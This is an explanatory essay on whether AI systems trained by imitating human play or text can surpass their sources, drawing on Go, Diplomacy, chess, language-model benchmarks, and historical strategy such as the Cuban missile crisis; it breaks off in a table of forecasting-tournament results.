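AlphaGo Zero, announced in 2017, used no human games. It started with random play and ran 1,600 simulations of tree search before each move. Its network then learned to predict the moves the search selected and the winner of each game. This is still a kind of imitation, but the demonstrator is a search stronger than the network, and it improves as the network does. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.

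DeepMind also trained the same type of network on human games. This network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network but played worse, and the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours of training. Jacob and colleagues found a similar contrast with KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns from self-play. Three of its networks, ranging from strong amateur to superhuman, matched professionals' moves only 35–43% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the much weaker imitator.

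Search was also essential to AlphaGo Zero's strength. The final version was rated 5,185 on DeepMind's scale with search and 3,055 without it. The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol was rated 3,739, so without search even the self-taught network was weaker than that program.

AlphaGo therefore shows that human games can be a good starting point for a program that then uses self-play and search. It is not evidence that copying human moves alone can produce superhuman play, and AlphaGo Zero showed that Go programs don't need human games.

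### Diplomacy without negotiation

Human games are harder to replace in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players each try to win by controlling 18 of the 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. All players write their orders in secret and reveal them together, and an attack often needs another player's support. In the no-press version players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

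Self-play works well in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, because it can approach a strategy that doesn't lose on average against anyone. It has no such guarantee in Diplomacy, where programs that practise only with one another may settle on habits of cooperation that humans don't share. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier self-play program, DORA, that became superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy but did badly with other kinds of player in the full game.

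DipNet, the first deep-learning agent for no-press Diplomacy, was an imitator. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (*No Press Diplomacy*, 2019) trained it on more than 150,000 human games, and it beat the popular programs with handwritten rules. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, 2020) built a better imitator from 46,148 games, copying only the moves of players with above-average ratings, and then added search to make SearchBot.

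SearchBot looks ahead by one turn. For each player, it takes the sets of orders that are most probable under the imitation policy. It repeatedly samples a set for every player, estimates the outcome, and shifts probability towards the orders that would have done better against the other players' choices. To estimate an outcome, it has the imitation policy play all seven sides for two or three more rounds of movement, then applies a value network trained on human results.

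Seven equally good players would each average 14.3% of the points. Against six copies of DipNet, the new imitator scored 20.2%, and SearchBot scored 51.1%. The top two finishers at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention also played against six copies of each program. They averaged 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against the new imitator and 5.7% against SearchBot, though each figure comes from only 35 games.

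On a popular Diplomacy website, SearchBot averaged a score of 26.6% in 116 anonymous games against humans and ranked 17th of 901 players. The researchers fixed bugs and updated the model during the three months of testing, so the results cover more than one version of the program. They still suggest that one turn of search lifted the agent above most of the people it learned from, but not above the best.

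Gray and colleagues trained a network to imitate SearchBot, using games that SearchBot played against itself. The imitator was weaker than SearchBot but harder to exploit than the network that imitated humans. An opponent trained to beat six copies of a network scored at least 42% against the SearchBot imitator and 54% against the imitator of humans.

### Self-play that stays close to human play

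Gray and colleagues' search considers only moves that humans are likely to make, but nothing keeps it close to human play when it chooses among them. Jacob and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the imitation policy. Each player in the search maximizes

$$u(\pi)-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$$

where *u* is the expected score, π the planned policy, τ the human policy, and *D*_KL a measure of how far π departs from τ. If the expected score *Q*(*y*) of each option is fixed, the best policy gives option *y* a probability proportional to τ(*y*)exp(*Q*(*y*)/λ).

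Suppose humans choose one set of orders 80% of the time and another 20% of the time. The first has an expected score of 0.10 and the second 0.30. At λ = 1, the planner chooses the second set 23% of the time. This rises to 65% at λ = 0.1 and almost 100% at λ = 0.01.

With λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human orders as well as the imitator and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it averaged 32.9% in a mixed group of eight programs, compared with 31.3% for search without the penalty and 7.9% for the imitator. A small penalty for departing from human behaviour therefore seems to make the agent slightly stronger, probably because the agent then predicts human-like opponents more accurately.

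Bakhtin and colleagues used this planning method to train an agent, Diplodocus, through self-play. Diplodocus learns from the resulting plans and values, while the penalty keeps its model of the other players close to human play. Because people differ, it samples λ from a range when predicting their moves. It uses a low λ for its own moves, which lets it respond well to human habits without copying them.

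The researchers tested two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Every game had one bot and six anonymous humans. The two versions had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games, and ranked first and third by Elo. This is stronger evidence of surpassing humans than SearchBot's website ranking, but it is evidence about planning and self-play combined with imitation. Bakhtin and colleagues themselves write that behavioural clones fall short of the humans they copy in chess, Go and Diplomacy. (In chess, the weakest Maia networks are an exception.)

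### Inferring the reasoning behind an action

Instead of adding search during play, a language model can learn to write out reasoning that leads to an expert's action. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LeAct*, published such a method in July 2026. The model sees a situation and a description of what the expert did, and writes eight possible explanations. Each explanation *z* receives the score

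$$\Delta=\ln p(y|x,z)-\ln p(y|x)$$

where *p*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model gives to the expert's action *y* in situation *x*. If an explanation raises this probability from 20% to 60%, Δ is 1.10. The method keeps up to two explanations with positive scores and trains the model to write them, followed by the expert's choice. It then repeats the process with the improved model.

The benefit of LeAct depended on the size of the game. In the smallest of three simplified poker games, with about 4,000 situations, direct imitation of the expert worked better than LeAct. In the largest, with about 80,000, a perfect opponent could exploit the directly trained model for 0.498 and the LeAct model for 0.092. The LeAct model also beat the directly trained model by 0.06 big blinds per hand in Flop Hold'em, a much larger poker game. Selecting the explanations at random gave worse results.

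The evidence from a simulated robot that stacks cubes is mixed. After LeAct training, the average attempt placed 35% of the cubes correctly, down from 54% before it. The best of 64 attempts improved from 82% to 89%.

The experts were game-solving programs, a trained poker network and, for the cubes, other language models, rather than humans. The explanations are reasoning that helps another model reach the expert's decision. They can't be a record of how a solver reached it, because a solver doesn't reason in sentences. Human records would pose a further problem, because an explanation that makes a common blunder easier to predict would also pass the test. Yang and colleagues' method selects for agreement with the expert, so it needs an expert that chooses good actions.

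### What search needs

To search, a program must be able to work out what would follow from a move. In chess and Go, the rules determine this exactly. Diplomacy's rules are just as exact, but the outcome also depends on the orders that six other players submit at the same time. The program therefore needs a model of those players, which it can learn from recorded games.

The number of options also limits how much search can add. A Diplomacy unit has 26 valid orders on average, and each additional unit a player controls multiplies the number of combinations. SearchBot examines only a small sample, and in some endgames that sample contained no move that could prevent a loss. In StarCraft II, which has far more options, the agent that used search was barely stronger than the best one that didn't.

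Search also depends on a good value estimate, because it usually stops long before the game ends. It favours positions with high estimates, including those that the network overrates. The results of human games can be enough to train a usable estimate. Allie's value estimates predicted the outcomes of games about as well as Stockfish did after examining a million positions, perhaps because Allie also receives the players' ratings. But each game has many positions and only one result, so a network can easily memorize games instead of learning to judge positions. Allie's value predictions began to show this problem when the researchers halved the training data. AlphaGo's developers had the same problem with human Go games, and solved it by generating 30 million self-play games and taking one position from each.

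## Do language models trained on text surpass its authors?

Text is a richer record than a list of moves. Authors explain their reasoning, report measurements and correct one another, so a model that learns to predict text may pick up some of the calculation that a game archive leaves out. Language models already cover more subjects than any one author. As Silver and Sutton (2025) point out in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, one model can write poetry and solve physics problems, and nobody has read as widely as it has. A model could achieve this breadth by copying each author on the subject that author knows best. It is harder to say whether a model can surpass the best author on that author's own subject.

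Language models learn in stages. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous collection of text. This stage is imitation, and it produces a base model. Developers then fine-tune the base model on examples of helpful answers and usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes successful attempts more likely. Claims about what imitation can achieve concern the base model, but almost everyone uses models that have also been through the later stages.

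### Predicting more than the writer knew

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI safety researcher Yudkowsky (2023) argues that predicting text can take more intelligence than writing it. Suppose a web page lists numbers followed by their two prime factors, such as 8,633, 89 and 97. The author only had to pick two primes and multiply them. A model that reads from left to right sees the product first, so it has to factor 8,633 to predict what comes next. Scientific papers pose a similar problem because their results sections report experimental outcomes that the researchers may not have foreseen. Authors also spend hours revising passages that the model must predict one token at a time.

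Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to mistakes. Predicting exactly which error someone will make requires understanding that person very well, even though making the error takes no special ability. An actress who plays the person convincingly will reproduce the errors, but this doesn't make her equally error-prone.

*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the astronomer Tycho Brahe as its example. Brahe recorded the positions of the planets in the late 1500s but never found the laws behind them. Johannes Kepler later used the records to discover that planets move in ellipses. A model trained on text up to 1601 and asked to predict each entry in Brahe's journal would do better the more it understood about planetary motion, even though Brahe didn't understand it himself.

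Some invented figures show how large the reward could be. Suppose Brahe's readings scatter around the true position of Mars by 2 arcminutes, and his own forecasts miss it by 10. A model that forecasts as well as Brahe has an average squared error of 10² + 2² = 104 when it predicts his next entry. A model that knows the orbit has an error of only 4. If each model states its uncertainty correctly as a normal distribution, the second has a cross-entropy loss that is lower by

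$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{104}{4}\approx 1.63$$

per entry. Training therefore does reward knowing more astronomy than the demonstrator.

The Brahe example works because the position of Mars largely determines what Brahe writes. A 1000-rated chess player's move depends instead on the player's judgement, so even a model that represents the fact that 3...Nf6 allows mate should predict the move as often as such players choose it. Yudkowsky's argument implies that a predictor could represent facts that the people it predicts don't know, but not that it will use those facts when it continues their text, because predicting a weak player accurately includes predicting the player's mistakes.

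### A rewarded skill may never develop

The factoring example also shows the argument's main weakness. If the primes had hundreds of digits, the training loss would still reward a model for factoring their product, but nobody knows a practical way to factor such a number on an ordinary computer. Yudkowsky himself writes that a GPT obviously won't manage it for large primes. The difficulty of a training task is therefore a poor guide to how much of it a network will master.

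Several readers made this objection in comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. One argued that the lowest possible loss tells us little about the loss a particular network will reach, which depends on its design and on how much it can compute. Another accused the essay of treating the claim that the training task is prediction as if it showed that the trained network is a predictor. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky endorsed a modest reading, on which prediction is like playing chess or calculating digits of pi in that a learner can keep improving after it reaches human level. This reading rebuts the view that human authorship sets a limit by definition, but it leaves open how far real models get.

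Training also rewards a rare skill very little. If Brahe's entries made up one token in 100 million, learning the orbit of Mars would reduce the model's average loss by less than 0.00000002. Slightly better punctuation could reduce it by as much, and a network of limited size will probably use its capacity for punctuation first.

A network can also predict well without finding the underlying law. Astronomers before Kepler forecast planetary positions with epicycles, which are circles whose centres move along other circles. A network could similarly learn a curve that predicts Mars's position well without representing anything like an ellipse or gravity. The supplement concedes that language models trained on orbital trajectories have failed to apply Newtonian mechanics, and that modern models are "not quite there yet" as students who exceed their teachers. It argues only that models could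 exceed their teachers in principle. A later note says that AI systems have begun to do new mathematics.

If Anyone Builds It also suggests, less ambitiously, that a model could learn the general reasoning skills people use and then apply them faster and with fewer slips. This resembles the clean-up effect in the early cloning experiments, and it doesn't require the model to discover anything the writers of its training text missed. The supplement cites AlphaGo as evidence, but AlphaGo owed most of its strength to self-play and search.

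### Asking for a wiser person

In March 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he disputed the claim that next-token prediction can't surpass human performance. He argued that a user could ask a capable enough network what a person of great insight and wisdom would do, and that the network could answer even if no such person existed, as long as it could extrapolate from real people.

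The proposal resembles setting Maia-3's rating input above that of any human player. Maia-3's training games all come with numerical ratings, yet the rating input still seems to become unreliable near the top of the human range. Text rarely comes with such a label. When a document introduces someone as a genius, an ordinary author usually wrote that person's lines. Asking a language model for wisdom may therefore produce what an average writer thinks a wise person would say.

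A novelist can spend a week writing a reply that a fictional genius gives at once. A model that learns to predict the reply has to produce it without that week of work, so if it succeeds, it would at least be quicker than the novelist.

Asking a model for expertise can also lead it to draw on its best sources instead of its typical ones. It can then surpass the average author, and every individual author if the questions cover enough subjects. To surpass the best source on one subject, the model has to extrapolate from the difference between bad and good reasoning to reasoning better than any it has seen. Pretraining never checks this step, because the training data contains no text from a wiser person to compare with the prediction. Sutskever has since become less confident about how well models generalize. In November 2025 he told Patel that they do it much worse than people, which makes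 it risky to rely on a model to extrapolate wisdom.

### The case for experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, think progress now depends on agents learning from experience, meaning the consequences of their own actions. They expect agents that learn mainly this way to become superhuman. Crouse (2025), in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, reports their view that models will soon reach the limit of what they can learn from people in fields such as science, programming and mathematics.

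That limit is tighter in some subjects than in others. Reading cannot reveal a particle's mass if nobody has measured it, unless the mass follows from other measurements. But in mathematics, a theorem that nobody has proved may still follow from axioms already in print. Brahe's journal is an intermediate case, because it contained enough information for Kepler to find the shape of the orbits, although Brahe had not found it.

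Kepler proposed orbits, calculated where each would put Mars, and rejected those that disagreed with the observations, which is more than predicting the next entry. Although the observations were old, he was learning from his own failed attempts, which is closer to what Silver and Sutton call experience than to imitation. Their argument is strongest as a claim about feedback. To surpass the people whose writing it learned from, a learner needs a way to test ideas other than asking what those people would have written. Old measurements or a program that checks proofs can provide one.

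### Learning after training ends

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects that imitation can't teach a model to keep learning as people do. A person's brain changes over the years spent mastering a field, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends. To imitate the person over those years, the model would have to reproduce the effects of all that learning without changing its weights. Byrnes compares this to making a frozen network imitate a reinforcement learning program through millions of updates, using only the network's temporary internal activity.

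Byrnes illustrates the point with a thought experiment. Suppose researchers train a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, then put several linear algebra textbooks in its prompt and ask it to solve problems that go beyond them. He predicts that the model would fail. Ideas in linear algebra build on one another, so a reader who doesn't understand matrix multiplication can't make sense of eigenvectors. For each token it writes, the model has only a fixed number of layers in which to work through all these ideas. It can write notes to itself, but in Byrnes's view the notes just make the textbook longer, and the model has to decode them in the same number of layers.

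Byrnes's critics reply that a model could learn to write notes that restate a hard idea so simply that the early layers can process it. They add that the network stores its results from earlier tokens and can use them when it processes later ones. Byrnes answers that each layer can use only the results of earlier layers, so every new token still has to pass through all the layers in order. They disagree about whether any explanation could be simple enough, and no calculation settles that. His critics mostly expect models to learn this note-taking through reinforcement learning. If they are right, language models could keep learning, but they would not have acquired that ability through imitation.

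Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes a similar disagreement in the industry. Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in 2025 and Sutskever agreed, while Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said the problem might be easier than it seems. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfactory solution in 2026. A method that updates the weights during use could prove Amodei and Douglas right without contradicting Byrnes.

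When Byrnes proposed the linear algebra test, nobody had run it. The Brahe example describes the same kind of test with a cut-off date of 1601. Training only on text from before the cut-off would separate discovery from recall, and the examiners would already know the answer. But the test would be hard to do well. A single later footnote left in the training text, or the wording of the question, could give the discovery away. There is also far less text from before 1601 than today's models learn from, so a failure might only show that the model had too little training text.

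### Predicting research results

Yudkowsky's remark about results sections suggests a more practical test, because researchers constantly publish new findings. Luo and colleagues built such a test, BrainBench, and reported the results in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024). They took abstracts from a neuroscience journal and had experts change the findings in each one while keeping it coherent. The task is to pick which of the two versions, original or altered, reports the actual findings. The researchers counted the version to which a language model gave the higher probability as its answer.

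On BrainBench, the models chose correctly 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for 171 neuroscientists and 50% for guessing. Models further trained for conversation did worse than their base versions, so the later stages of training can't explain the advantage. BrainBench is therefore some of the best evidence that a model trained only to imitate text can outperform experts in their own field.

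The task is narrow, however, because choosing between two findings is much easier than predicting one from scratch, and someone else had already thought of the experiment. The human score is also an average over individuals. A vote among many neuroscientists might have scored higher, and a model trained on thousands of papers has a similar advantage. The models could be better than each expert at judging what usually happens in such experiments without understanding the brain any better than the field does.

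### Chess learned from text

Chess allows a more direct comparison with the authors. The strongest evidence from the early language models comes from GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI released in September 2023. It learned to predict text and then to follow instructions. Ruoss and colleagues gave it the moves of each game in standard notation and let it continue the text. It earned a Lichess blitz rating of 1755 against bots and solved 66.5% of their puzzles. The policy network of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program, solved 56.1% without search.

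GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's rating of 1755 is respectable for a model not designed to play chess, but it isn't evidence that the model surpassed the people it learned from. If it learned from players rated 1800 or higher, like the OpenAI models that Burns and colleagues tested, it was probably weaker than nearly all of those players. The ratings may come from different pools, so this comparison is rough. Some chess books and annotations are by grandmasters, who are far stronger still.

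Most chat models that followed were worse. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 of them, all from 2025 or earlier, in more than 800 games, and none beat Maia 1100, the weakest Maia network. The best, OpenAI's o3, chose one of Stockfish's top three moves in about 60% of test positions, compared with 78% for Maia 1100. o3 also solved 56% of the puzzles, compared with 75% for Maia 1100, and no other language model in the puzzle test reached 15%.

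Newer models have overtaken this result. ChessBenchLLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* estimates language models' ratings from their games against each other and against programs whose ratings it holds fixed, including two Maia networks. The table shows some of its figures from mid-November 2026.

| Player | Rating | 95% interval | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium reasoning | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 |
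| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high reasoning | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 |
| Maia 1900 | 1816 | fixed | 262 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 |
| Maia 1100 | 1628 | fixed | 537 |
| Random legal moves | 400 | fixed | 2,003 |

The leading models are now clearly stronger than Maia 1100, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is probably stronger than Maia 1900. ChessBenchLLM warns that most models have played few games and would probably do worse against humans, who are better at exploiting systematic weaknesses. It converts Gemini's rating of 2243 to a FIDE rating of roughly 2130, which is the level of a strong club player and well below the best players whose games and books are available as text.

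Liu and colleagues use a different scale from ChessBenchLLM. They rate Maia 1100 at 2220 and random play at 1524, while ChessBenchLLM rates them at 1628 and 400. The gap between o3 and Maia 1100 is more similar, at 272 points on one scale and 294 on the other.

A model can also know more about chess than its score shows. In *LLM CHESS*, by Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 44 models each played 30 games against an opponent that moved at random. Models without special training in reasoning won 0.7% of their games on average, but 72% of their games ended because they failed to follow the instructions or choose a valid move. ChessBenchLLM gives GPT-3.5-turbo, a chat model, a rating of −500, more than 2,100 points below GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. Just under half of the chat model's first attempts at a move were legal. The two models have similar names and date from about the same time, so the difference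 suggests that training for conversation, or the form of the prompt, can hide a skill learned in pretraining.

In October 2026, researchers at Princeton released Queen, a language model that plays chess and explains its moves. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports a rating of 2697 for the whole system and 2987 for the Leela chess engine network it contains. Without that network, the language model was rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games. Queen learned to put an engine's output into words, so its high rating shows little about what a model can learn about chess from human writing.

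### Separating imitation from reinforcement learning

The top models in the chess table write out long chains of reasoning before they move, but GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct doesn't. ChessBenchLLM rates several models both with and without this reasoning.

| Model | Rating with reasoning | Rating without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1085 | 220 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1430 | 487 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1072 | 645 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1148 | 172 |
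| GPT-5.5 | 378 | 103 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1010 | 175 |

GPT-5 used its medium reasoning setting and the others used their high setting. Reasoning adds 275 to 976 rating points. Without it, most of these models are rated below random play, largely because illegal moves forfeit games. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct is still the highest-rated model that doesn't reason, three years after its release. The newer models' progress at chess therefore seems to come mostly from reasoning, with little sign that they have become better at predicting good moves directly.

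Written reasoning serves some of the same purpose as search, since the model can consider a move, work out the reply and choose a different move. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) describes the reasoning of Gemini 3 models as drawing on ideas such as king safety and pawn structure. Those ideas come from human writing, but the habit of using them at length before every move comes at least partly from reinforcement learning. A model that answers without reasoning has usually had the same reinforcement learning, so neither kind of play isolates the effect of imitation.

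Liu and colleagues come closer by measuring one model after each stage of additional training. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, started with a rating of 1335. Fine-tuning it on chess discussions and on games that other language models had played raised its rating to 1612. Reinforcement learning with rewards from Stockfish then raised it to 1776. Imitation appears to have contributed more than reinforcement learning, but the margins of error for the last two ratings overlap. The fine-tuning also wasn't pure imitation, because the researchers had filtered the games by move quality and the original Qwen3-8B was not a base model.

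In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues gave mathematics and programming problems to base models and to versions of the same models trained further with reinforcement learning. With one attempt per problem, the reinforcement-trained versions solved more. With many attempts, the base models caught up and often solved more of the problems at least once. In these experiments, reinforcement learning mainly made the models more likely to produce solutions that the base models already produced occasionally.

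A base model's rare successes are worth little without a way to recognize them. If it solves a problem in one attempt out of a thousand, it has a chance of

$$1-(1-0.001)^{5000}\approx 99\%$$

of succeeding at least once in 5,000 attempts. Majority voting would almost certainly discard the right answer, because a wrong one would be more common. A program that checks proofs would find it. Imitation combined with a checker could therefore produce a proof that no author ever wrote, but part of the credit would belong to the checker and to the thousands of attempts.

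In 2026, AI models proved famous conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. On those problems, they surpassed everyone whose work they had learned from. But their training included much more than imitation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment for a model that has helped to solve long-standing open problems. The proofs show that systems that begin by imitating human text can go beyond it, but how much imitation contributed is still unclear.

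Long proofs also limit how far the comparison by Yue and colleagues extends. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 steps and a base model gets each one right 99% of the time. It completes the proof in about one attempt in 23,000. If reinforcement learning raises the reliability of each step to 99.9%, the model succeeds in 37% of attempts. The base model could already produce every step, but without the extra training, finding the whole proof might have taken too much computation. To measure the contribution of imitation, researchers would have to give a frontier base model the same conjectures, proof checker and computing budget as its reinforcement-trained version.

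## Could a system trained on the historical record outdo historical strategists?

No method can grade a decision to mobilize an army or blockade an island as reliably as a computer can check each step of a proof. A system trained on records of war, diplomacy and politics could probably avoid many mistakes that individual leaders made. It is much less clear that the system could outdo the best leaders, because those records meet only some of the conditions that let chess models outplay their demonstrators.

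### Unique campaigns and recurring problems

A vote needs several people to choose in the same situation, but a leader usually faces each major decision once, and nobody else faces exactly the same one. There are also far fewer wars than chess games to learn from. Ten months of Lichess play produced about a billion games, whereas standard lists include roughly a hundred wars between states since 1816.

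Each campaign is new, but so are most chess positions after the opening, and imitators play those well because the network pools what it learned from similar positions. A model trained on campaigns might likewise pool decisions about long supply lines, divided commands or allies with different aims, which recur from ancient wars to modern ones. But it would have far less data. Even the digit-reading networks needed thousands of examples to overcome mostly wrong labels, and campaigns vary in many more ways than handwritten sevens do.

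Commentators can supply many of the missing judgements of a historical decision. Generations of historians, officers and staff-college students have written about Waterloo and Gettysburg, and many argue about what the commander should have done. A model that predicts their text can average their judgements with those of the commanders. Commentators also have months to think and can read the papers of both sides. Forecasting tournaments provide even more judgements of the same case. One, funded by the US government from 2010, had more than 9,000 participants and 600 questions, according to *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026).

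The system could also be useful without Napoleon's best ideas. As in chess, the benefit of blundering less often accumulates over many decisions. If a typical commander gets each of ten major decisions badly wrong 10% of the time, and the errors are independent, halving that rate raises the share of campaigns without a serious blunder from 35% to 60%. *Age of LLM* (2026) gives a small example, in which 15 language models played 54 matches of a strategy game with hidden information. The top model, GPT-5.5, won through consistency, not by thinking the longest, though it played only seven matches. About 58% of the models' illegal actions came from losing track of the state of the game.

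Speed is another advantage. Robert de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, argues that forecasters often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long. An AI system can look up how often similar situations led to each outcome, and can do a week of a person's research in half an hour. For one question, such a system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. De Neufville works with the company that built it, but his argument doesn't depend on that company's results. If the argument is right, a system could make up for poor intuition by using far more of the historical record than any strategist has read.

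### Do the experts write about what they know?

A system that only imitates its sources can outperform them if the better experts write more of the text on each subject. Writing about strategy partly meets this condition. For example, specialists on the Eastern Front write much of the text about it.

But knowing a subject well doesn't guarantee good judgement about it. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' political and economic predictions and checking which came true. The specialists did barely better than chance (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Tetlock later identified a small group of much more accurate forecasters, whom he called superforecasters. A model that learns each subject from the people who write most about it would mostly learn from the specialists. Many of those who write about a war also took part in it and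 have reputations to protect.

### What victory reveals

A win in chess is some evidence of good play because the players start with equal forces, which armies rarely do. The invented figures below show how unequal forces could mislead a model that learns from results.

| Commander's army | Attacks | Attacks won | Times holding position | Holds won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than the enemy's | 80 | 56 (70%) | 20 | 16 (80%) |
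| Smaller than the enemy's | 20 | 4 (20%) | 80 | 32 (40%) |
| All commanders | 100 | 60 (60%) | 100 | 48 (48%) |

Holding position works better for both large and small armies, but attacking looks better overall because commanders attack mainly when they outnumber the enemy. A model that receives the size of each army can correct for this, but not for factors nobody recorded, such as troop morale or a rumour that influenced the commander. StarCraft II agents learned from recorded results to outperform imitation, but they had millions of recorded games in which both sides started equal.

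### Trying out decisions that nobody made

Search could replace some of the missing evidence, but only where a program can work out the result of an untried decision, as in Diplomacy. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) uses the game's engine to compute the results of 5,040 sets of orders, holding the other players' orders fixed. Four fifths of these sets are alternatives to what the players did. Language models fine-tuned to predict the results did much better when they also received the other players' orders.

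No engine can compute what Germany would have done in July 1914 if Britain had made its intentions clear earlier. A wargame can provide rules, but people write them, so a program that searches will find the best move in the designers' model of war and will underrate supply problems if the designers did.

Where exact rules do exist, even a little search can outdo a language model. *Legal Is Not Good* (2026) tested inexpensive models on a new strategy game. A search lasting 60 milliseconds won 95% of its games against a simple rule-based player. The best model won 40%, and the others won none.

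### Shared doctrines and expected moves

A vote among leaders and commentators also cancels out their mistakes only if they make different ones. In August 1914 Germany, France, Russia and Austria-Hungary all began the war by attacking, and none won the quick victory its planners sought. Their general staffs shared a faith in the offensive, so they would have voted to attack.

Later commentators could see how badly those attacks went, but they share errors of their own because they read one another, work from the same archives and know who won. If the correlation between their errors were 0.5, any number of them would be equivalent to no more than two independent judges.

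A common choice can also be bad because it is common. A sound chess move usually remains sound when the opponent expects it, since both players see the whole board. A surprise attack doesn't. Suppose an army can advance by a main road or a mountain pass, and the defender can guard only one of them. An attack succeeds 20% of the time on the guarded route and 80% on the other. In the record, 70% of commanders took the road. A defender who has read the same record guards the road, with these results:

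| Attacker | Takes the road | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy imitator | Always | 20% |
| Imitator at temperature 1 | 70% of the time | 38% |
| Attacker who chooses at random | 50% of the time | 50% |

Lowering the temperature made chess imitators stronger, but it makes this imitator weaker by making its choices more predictable. An attacker who chooses at random with equal odds succeeds half the time whatever the defender does, but training by imitation does not favor those odds.

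Diplomacy offers some evidence that strong strategies can lie outside normal human practice. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how Diplodocus, the agent that combined imitation with planning and self-play, often abandoned areas that people would consider vital and pushed into more defensible ones. One experienced player suspected that humans could improve their average results by playing this way, but disliked the risk of throwing away a promising game. A model trained only on human games would have had few examples of such play to learn from, and its training would have done little to favor it.

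### The Cuban missile crisis

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 shows how much a vote depends on who votes and when. After the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, President John F. Kennedy gathered a group of advisers, the Executive Committee (ExComm), which debated the response for almost two weeks. Its recorded deliberations run to 260,000 words over 43 hours, according to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), and few historical decisions have left such a full record of the reasoning behind them.

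| Decision | Most advisers | Most later historians |
|---|---|---|
| First response, on 16 October | Air strike | Naval blockade |
| First response, from 18 October | Naval blockade | Naval blockade |
| Soviet offer of a missile trade, on 27 October | Refuse a public trade | Make the trade |

On the first day, most of the advisers, like Kennedy, leaned towards bombing the missile sites in Cuba. A greedy model of those first opinions, which picks the most common one, would therefore have selected bombing. After two days of argument, most of the advisers preferred a blockade, which would give the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev time to back down, though the military chiefs still recommended a strike. The advisers reached this better answer by criticizing one another's proposals.

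The second decision went against the majority. On 27 October Khrushchev publicly offered to remove the missiles if the United States removed its own from Turkey. Most advisers objected that a public trade would betray an ally, but Kennedy thought the offer would seem reasonable to most of the world. That evening his brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would go within a few months, provided the arrangement stayed secret. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal the next morning. A week before Khrushchev's offer, Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, had suggested giving up the missiles in Turkey, and his colleagues had attacked the idea. The option that helped to end the crisis was therefore in the record early on, but greedy play would have discarded it as a minority view.

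A vote among today's historians would probably favour both the blockade and the trade, but the result depends on when the vote is held. American officials concealed the trade for more than 25 years, and many accounts credited the outcome to Kennedy's firmness. In 1989 Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, admitted that he had edited Robert Kennedy's memoir to hide the trade. A model trained on books from the 1970s would probably have learned that refusing concessions works. Training on hundreds of authors would not have helped much, because they all relied on the same few insiders.

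Historians also know facts that Kennedy's advisers didn't. The Soviet force in Cuba had about 40,000 troops, several times the American estimate, and roughly a hundred short-range nuclear warheads. An invasion could easily have led to nuclear war. If a model advises against invading because its training data mentions the warheads, it is using information that nobody in Washington had, so its answer isn't evidence of better judgement. A fair comparison would give the model only the information the advisers had.

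The historians may also approve of the blockade partly because the crisis ended peacefully. If the Soviet Union had used the time to finish the missile sites and then refused to leave, many historians might blame the blockade for the delay, even though it would have been the same decision, made on the same evidence.

### Forecasting world events

Forecasting tournaments avoid hindsight because nobody knows the answers yet, and they measure skill because the forecasts can later be checked against what happened. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI systems, or bots, compete with professional forecasters. It combines the forecasts of the ten best bots and compares them with those of ten professionals. On the scale below, zero means the two teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

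| Tournament | Bot team's score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
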